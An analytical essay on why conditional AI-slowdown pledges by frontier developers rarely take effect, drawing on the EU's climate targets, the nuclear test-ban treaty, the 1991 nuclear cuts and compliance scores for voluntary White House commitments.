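The evidence about the EU's sincerity is mixed, partly because the pledge came from a group of governments. The EU had prepared for a global deal by writing a procedure for tightening its targets into its 2009 law on emissions trading. In July 2010 ministers from Britain, France and Germany argued for 30 per cent even without such a deal. But Poland blocked more modest steps in 2011 and 2012. A government that disliked the higher target could support the 2007 offer as long as its condition was unlikely to be met, so the offer probably had both sincere and reluctant backers. A company's board can be divided in the same way.

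In 2019, the EU's emissions were about 24 per cent below their 1990 level. In 2020 they were about 31 per cent below it, partly because the pandemic closed much of the economy. The EU therefore made roughly the cut it had offered, even though the condition for that offer was never met.

The comparison with AI is weakest on the value of acting alone. If Europe cuts its emissions, the climate benefits even if America emits as much as before, although factories moving abroad may offset some of the cut. If one developer pauses while an equally capable rival carries on, the public may be no safer. A developer therefore has a better reason than the EU had to insist that its condition be met before it acts.

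### A test ban that works without being in force

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in September 1996 and prohibits all nuclear explosions. It takes effect 180 days after ratification by 44 named states, all of which had nuclear power or research reactors and took part in the final negotiations. At the end of 2024, 178 states had ratified, including 35 of the 44. Of the other nine, India, Pakistan and North Korea had not signed. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States had signed but not ratified, and Russia had withdrawn its ratification in 2023.

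The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is the best available test of whether better verification would help stalled pledges take effect. When the American Senate rejected it in 1999 by 51 votes to 48, opponents doubted that anyone could detect small secret tests, and most of the planned monitoring network did not exist. The network now has about 300 working stations, which monitor for explosions underground, in the oceans and in the air, and sample the air for radioactive particles. It detected all six of North Korea's declared tests between 2006 and 2017, including the first, which had a yield below one kiloton. The Senate had not voted on the treaty again by the end of 2024.

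Some doubt about verification remains because the monitoring network for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty can miss very small explosions. Inspections of suspicious sites, the strongest means of verification, cannot begin until the treaty is in force. Developers could make the same mistake by agreeing to admit each other's inspectors only after a joint pause begins.

The requirement that all 44 named states ratify the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty explains its failure to take effect much better than the lack of a judge does. The United Nations keeps the list of ratifications, so anyone can check whether the condition has been met. Britain, China and Russia had insisted on naming the states whose ratification was essential, and India announced before the treaty opened for signature that it would not sign, so the negotiators knew the condition was unlikely to be met soon. Some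 of them may have liked the clause for that reason, though a government that seriously wanted India inside the ban would also have asked for it.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty of the same period, needed ratification by any 65 states. Hungary became the 65th in October 1996, which started a 180-day countdown. The American Senate approved the convention five days before it took effect, under pressure because it would begin even without the United States. A quorum pushes latecomers to join before the treaty starts, whereas a list of required states lets any one of them block it. Drafting explains only part of the difference in outcome, because chemical weapons also mattered less to the big powers than nuclear ones.

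The test ban also shows that considerable restraint can accompany an inactive pledge. Between 1999 and the end of 2024, only North Korea openly carried out nuclear explosions. The other nuclear powers stopped voluntarily, for reasons that included cost, protest and the ability to study weapons by computer simulation. Frontier developers have no substitute for training comparable to simulation, and training is the main way they improve their product. Training runs also lack a monitoring network as good as the test ban's, because they produce no seismic waves to detect.

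### Cuts that did not wait

On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw all its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons from abroad and destroy them, and take tactical nuclear weapons off its ships in normal times. He asked the Soviet Union to do the same but did not make the American cuts depend on its answer. Eight days later Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar cuts and added a one-year halt to nuclear testing. By mid-1992 the United States had completed its withdrawals, and the other former Soviet republics had sent their tactical warheads back to Russia.

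Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union signed a treaty or agreed to inspections, so reciprocal cuts do not always require verification. The pledges also survived the Soviet Union's dissolution in December 1991, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, confirmed and extended them the next month.

Both governments had strong reasons to act anyway. After a failed coup in Moscow that August, both feared that the Soviet government could lose control of its warheads, and many of the weapons had lost their purpose when the Cold War ended in Europe. If Gorbachev had refused, the United States would still have had thousands of long-range warheads and could have retrieved some of the withdrawn naval weapons from storage. In the earlier inequality, *c*, the loss from holding back alone, was close to zero. A promisor in that position can act without much confidence in the other side.

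Without inspections, outsiders could never establish exactly how many warheads Russia had destroyed, and American officials later said it had not carried out all its promises about ground forces.

September's exchange about evaluators resembles the 1991 cuts. One side acted first, gave up little by doing so, and the other followed within a day. A joint pause in training would be very different. Developers have no surplus frontier models they would gladly give up, and a lead of a few months is a much smaller margin than thousands of warheads. The 1991 cuts also involved two leaders who could give orders to their armed forces, whereas several companies in at least two countries would have to agree to an AI slowdown.

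### The same tests applied to AI

Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September. But none of them announced that it would pause on a given date if the others agreed. This suggests that a joint slowdown was not blocked by just one or two holdouts. In that case, most developers would have declared themselves ready and named who was missing.

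The need for unanimity better explains why many conditional pledges never take effect if the competitors who must agree include Chinese developers. David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of advisers on science and technology, thinks China is very unlikely to join a global agreement, according to The Tribune's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action*. Anthropic could show how much China's participation matters by stating whether it would slow down if only its American rivals did.

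**Verification.** The pledges that have taken effect tend to have visible triggers. Altman could read Anthropic's promise in Amodei's essay, and American officials could inspect Emirati investment plans before issuing chip licences. But admitting evaluators is also much easier than pausing, so it is unclear whether these pledges took effect because their triggers were visible or because they were easy to fulfil. A better test would be a demanding promise with an obvious trigger, such as a developer's offer to postpone a finished model's release by two months if a named rival publicly did the same. If such offers also failed, poor verification could not be the main obstacle.

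Some pledges never take effect because nobody is accepted as the judge of whether their conditions have been met. The best example is OpenAI's 2018 promise to assist a safety-conscious rival that came close to AGI first. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) wrote in September that Anthropic was winning the AI race. Someone who agreed, and who thought AGI was near, could argue that OpenAI's condition had been met. OpenAI could reply that it was level with Anthropic, that AGI was further off, or that Anthropic did not share its values. Nobody had the authority to settle the disagreement. If a neutral body had ruled that the condition was met and OpenAI had still refused to assist Anthropic, the lack of a judge would not explain why the pledge failed.

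Appointing a judge may not be enough if the parties distrust it. Sacks accused METR of being intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* makes the complaint more specific. Open Philanthropy, one of METR's funders, was co-founded by Holden Karnofsky. He wrote the 2024 paper on if-then commitments, now works at Anthropic, and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. A rival could easily cite these ties to reject a finding it dislikes, though they do not show that METR has softened any.

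Karpf objects that evaluators who sit beside much better-paid Anthropic employees are likely to apply for jobs there eventually. He also points out that supervisors work inside banks because governments require it and can impose heavy fines, and he doubts that such monitoring works without those powers.

**Higher stakes.** The timing of several revisions fits the idea that developers weaken promises when keeping them would mean giving up more. OpenAI was a nonprofit research laboratory without a commercial product when it promised to assist a rival, and it left that promise out of its principles in April 2026. By September, Huamani and Chan reported, OpenAI and Anthropic were heading for potentially record stock market listings. Anthropic also dropped its promise to pause without waiting for rivals in 2026, as its models were becoming able to do much of the company's programming.

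This could happen to a developer that pledged sincerely, because the threshold described earlier rises with the loss from pausing alone. If that loss equals the gain from joint restraint, the developer needs to be 50 per cent sure that its rival has paused. If the loss grows to nine times the gain, it needs to be 90 per cent sure. It would then reject evidence it would once have accepted, even though it still wanted a joint pause as much as before.

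Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* argues that commercial rivals rarely restrain themselves, though scientific rivals may be able to. It contrasts the scientists who met at Asilomar in 1975 to agree on precautions for genetic engineering with Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus. Two cases cannot establish a rule, but they are consistent with the suspicion that AI developers would have found a pause easier in 2018 than in 2026.

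Some evidence suggests that cost does not always lead companies to drop their promises. Anthropic postponed its winter pretraining run when the stakes were especially high, and OpenAI put off its listing in 2026 while it continued its safety work. Companies can also drop a promise because they have changed their minds, as Altman's "ring of power" post suggests OpenAI may have done. Board papers from before the revision might show whether the board discussed the cost of keeping the promise.

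The Trump administration has blocked pledges that need government help by refusing to provide it. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Trump answered the call for a slowdown by insisting that "whoever wins AI wins". The administration had already cancelled requirements for developers to share safety test results with the government, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls*. China's state-run *Global Times* described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance.

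The coming change in Congress will be a partial test. Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, counts at least 250 Democratic seats in the new House of Representatives and 56 in the Senate. A bill supported by every Democrat would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster, and 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives to override a veto.

| Hurdle for an AI bill | Votes needed | Republicans needed if all Democrats agree |
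|---|---|---|
| End a Senate filibuster | 60 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 11 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | Up to 40 |

Wiblin thinks 60 votes in the Senate are probably attainable but expects overriding a veto to be very hard at today's level of concern. He cites polling in which four in five Americans want safety rules even if they slow development, so public opinion does not seem to be the obstacle. Congress could attach a measure to a bill that a president would find hard to veto, such as the annual defence bill. If Congress did pass a binding limit and developers complied and dropped their own conditions, government refusal would look like the real obstacle, but it would start to look like an excuse if developers asked for further conditions before supporting the limit.

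But official refusal does not explain why pledges that require no government action also fail to take effect. Trump did not stop OpenAI from publishing what evidence would convince it that Anthropic had slowed down, or Anthropic from naming the rivals whose restraint it was waiting for.

### What the compliance scores measure

Nobody appears to have published a systematic count of how many conditional AI pledges companies and governments have made, how many had their conditions met, and how many of those were then carried out. The prominent examples are a poor substitute because journalists notice dramatic promises and failures, and may overlook a small reciprocal arrangement that worked.

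The best measurements concern promises already in force. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the 16 companies that had signed the Biden administration's voluntary commitments, including those that joined after July 2023. It divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had outsiders try to make its models misbehave. A company earned a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed it had met the indicator. Two researchers separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on 363 (75.6 per cent), and the whole team settled the rest.

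The average score was 53.3 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83.3 per cent), and Apple scored lowest, with four (13.3 per cent). Apple signed only in July 2024, so it had less time. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, averaged 74.4 per cent, and the other ten companies averaged 40.7 per cent.

The weakest area was the protection of model weights, where 11 companies scored zero. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17 per cent in their summary and 22.9 per cent in their results. The lower figure seems right. Three companies earned two of the three available points, and none earned all three. If the two other companies that scored had one point each, the total would be eight out of a possible 48, or 16.7 per cent. If they had two each, it would be ten, or 20.8 per cent, which is still below 22.9 per cent.

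The scores measure disclosure, so a company that scored zero for protecting its weights may have taken precautions and kept them secret, sometimes for good security reasons. It had not promised to publish them. Companies may also have earned points for things they would have done anyway. All 16 reported what their models could do, which is also good advertising. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute told the Associated Press, in a report carried by the Los Angeles Times, that self-regulation has consistently failed to work. The scores are compatible with her view, but they cannot show what the companies would have done without the commitments.

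In Wang and colleagues' scoring, companies could also earn full marks on a pledge that did not apply to them, a problem that would be much worse for conditional pledges. The highest average, 92.2 per cent, was for marking AI-made sound and images so that people can recognise them, but many companies earned full marks because they made no such products. The eight companies that did make them averaged 83.9 per cent.

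A developer or government whose pledge has not been triggered has not broken it, but has not had to act on it either. Suppose developers make 20 conditional pledges, two are triggered, and developers keep one of those two. A scorecard could show that developers had not broken 95 per cent of their pledges, that only 10 per cent had taken effect, or that developers had kept half of those that did. A useful tracker would include all three figures and list the cases in which nobody could tell whether the trigger had occurred.

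The commitments companies made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul are a little closer to conditional pledges. The companies promised to publish safety frameworks and set thresholds at which a model's risk would be intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below those thresholds. The trigger is a model's capabilities, so even full compliance would not show whether developers respond to one another. By METR's count, 12 companies had published such frameworks in 2025. No public tracker appears to score how fully the signatories had kept the Seoul commitments in 2026.

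The White House did not set up a way to monitor the 2023 commitments, and it has not explained how it will monitor the 308-word accord of September 2026. Wang and colleagues recommended that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment. For a conditional pledge, the report could state whether the trigger had occurred, what the promisor had done to find out and what was still missing. A page or two would be enough, and publishing it would make it much more embarrassing if nobody was working towards the condition.

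### Free to slow down now

The day after Amodei's September essay, David Sacks, an ally of Trump, replied that Anthropic and OpenAI should "go ahead" and slow down if they thought their unreleased models were too dangerous. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reproduces his post, which described the two companies as a duopoly and noted their claim that their lead was growing. He therefore saw no need for permission, an antitrust exemption or evaluators to police weaker competitors. He also thought caution was in the companies' commercial interest, because a company whose model enabled a serious cyberattack could face enormous liability and customers want predictable products. If the companies refused to slow down without their preferred regulation, he would conclude that they were trying to capture the regulator or influence the election.

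The usual explanation for why many conditional pledges never take effect is that a company acting alone would only hand the lead to a competitor. *Pacing the Frontier*, an employee letter from July 2026, made a similar point about competitive pressure.

Both sides are partly right, to a degree that depends on the size of the lead. Suppose a developer is four months ahead and halves its speed while its rival continues at full speed. The rival catches up after eight months, having made eight months' progress to the leader's four. If the leader had stopped completely, the rival would have caught up after four months. In general, a developer with a lead of *g* months that slows to a fraction *s* of full speed loses its lead after *g*/(1 − *s*) months. By then it has given up (1 − *s*) × *g*/(1 − *s*) = *g* months of progress, so however it slows down, it can give up only as much progress as its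 lead before the rival overtakes it.

A developer with a lead can therefore do what Sacks asks, but only for a while. A lead of a few months allows a delay roughly as long as Anthropic's winter delay of at least six weeks. The developer cannot gain the year or two that Amodei wants unless others slow down as well. This calculation assumes that the rival's speed does not depend on the leader's. If followers make much of their progress by copying the leader, its restraint would slow them too, so the leader could hold back for longer.

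Sacks's advice is harder to follow than it sounds because he describes a duopoly. If Anthropic and OpenAI are level, neither has a lead over the other to give up. They could use their shared lead over everyone else, but only if each trusted the other to hold back. Sacks seemed to recognise this when he suggested that the two companies could avoid superintelligence if they would simply "agree not to build it". Such an agreement might break antitrust law, although in the same post he told them to stop pretending that the law prevented it.

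The claim that a lone slowdown "only transfers the lead" also needs more support than its defenders usually give. Losing the lead hurts a company's revenue whoever takes over, but it reduces safety only if the new leader is less careful. OpenAI and Anthropic have both let evaluators in and signed the White House accord, so either would have to explain why the other could not be trusted with the lead. Amodei promised that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which suggests that the condition is meant to protect commercial advantage as well as safety.

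Critics go further and argue that a developer gives up nothing by making a pledge that takes effect only if every rival joins, and gains good publicity. Karpf accepts that Amodei is sincere but thinks his proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company can revise them whenever they become inconvenient. The investor Michael Burry, quoted in Asianet Newsable's *Slow Down AI?*, called the appeals self-serving because a slowdown would protect the leading companies from competitors who were catching up. He also thought talk of danger was useful hype before a stock market listing.

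If a conditional pledge has not taken effect, that is weak evidence of bad faith, because even a sincere pledge requires nothing of the promisor until the trigger occurs. Suppose an observer thinks a promisor is equally likely to be sincere or insincere. A sincere promisor chooses conditions with a 10 per cent chance of being met in a given year, and an insincere one chooses conditions with a 2 per cent chance. If the conditions are not met within a year, the observer's estimate of the chance that the promisor is sincere should fall only from 50 to 48 per cent (0.90/1.88).

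The promisor's actions in the meantime are more informative. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had many times given up revenue or substantial parts of its lead for its mission. thezvi replied that the company sometimes does the right thing when that requires a sacrifice and sometimes does not. Anthropic has admitted evaluators and supported a binding law, which fits the hypothesis that it wants the trigger to occur. But it has not named the competitors it is waiting for or the proof it would accept, which fits the critics' hypothesis better. Altman has been vaguer about what he is promising to do. He said in September that "pacing" does not mean stopping, and that progress would be slower than it might be because safety cases and monitoring are costly. By that definition, OpenAI could claim to be pacing already.

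The EU's offer seems less open to the charge because it promised 20 per cent regardless and 30 per cent on a condition, so critics could see what the EU was willing to do alone. Anthropic is similarly trying a 14-day wait and wants a law to require 60 to 90 days, but it has not promised to keep the 14-day wait or to lengthen it if its rivals agree to wait. It could commit to 14 days unconditionally and to 60 once OpenAI and Google do the same. The unconditional wait would have to be long enough to burden Anthropic a little, or Karpf and Burry would have the same complaint.
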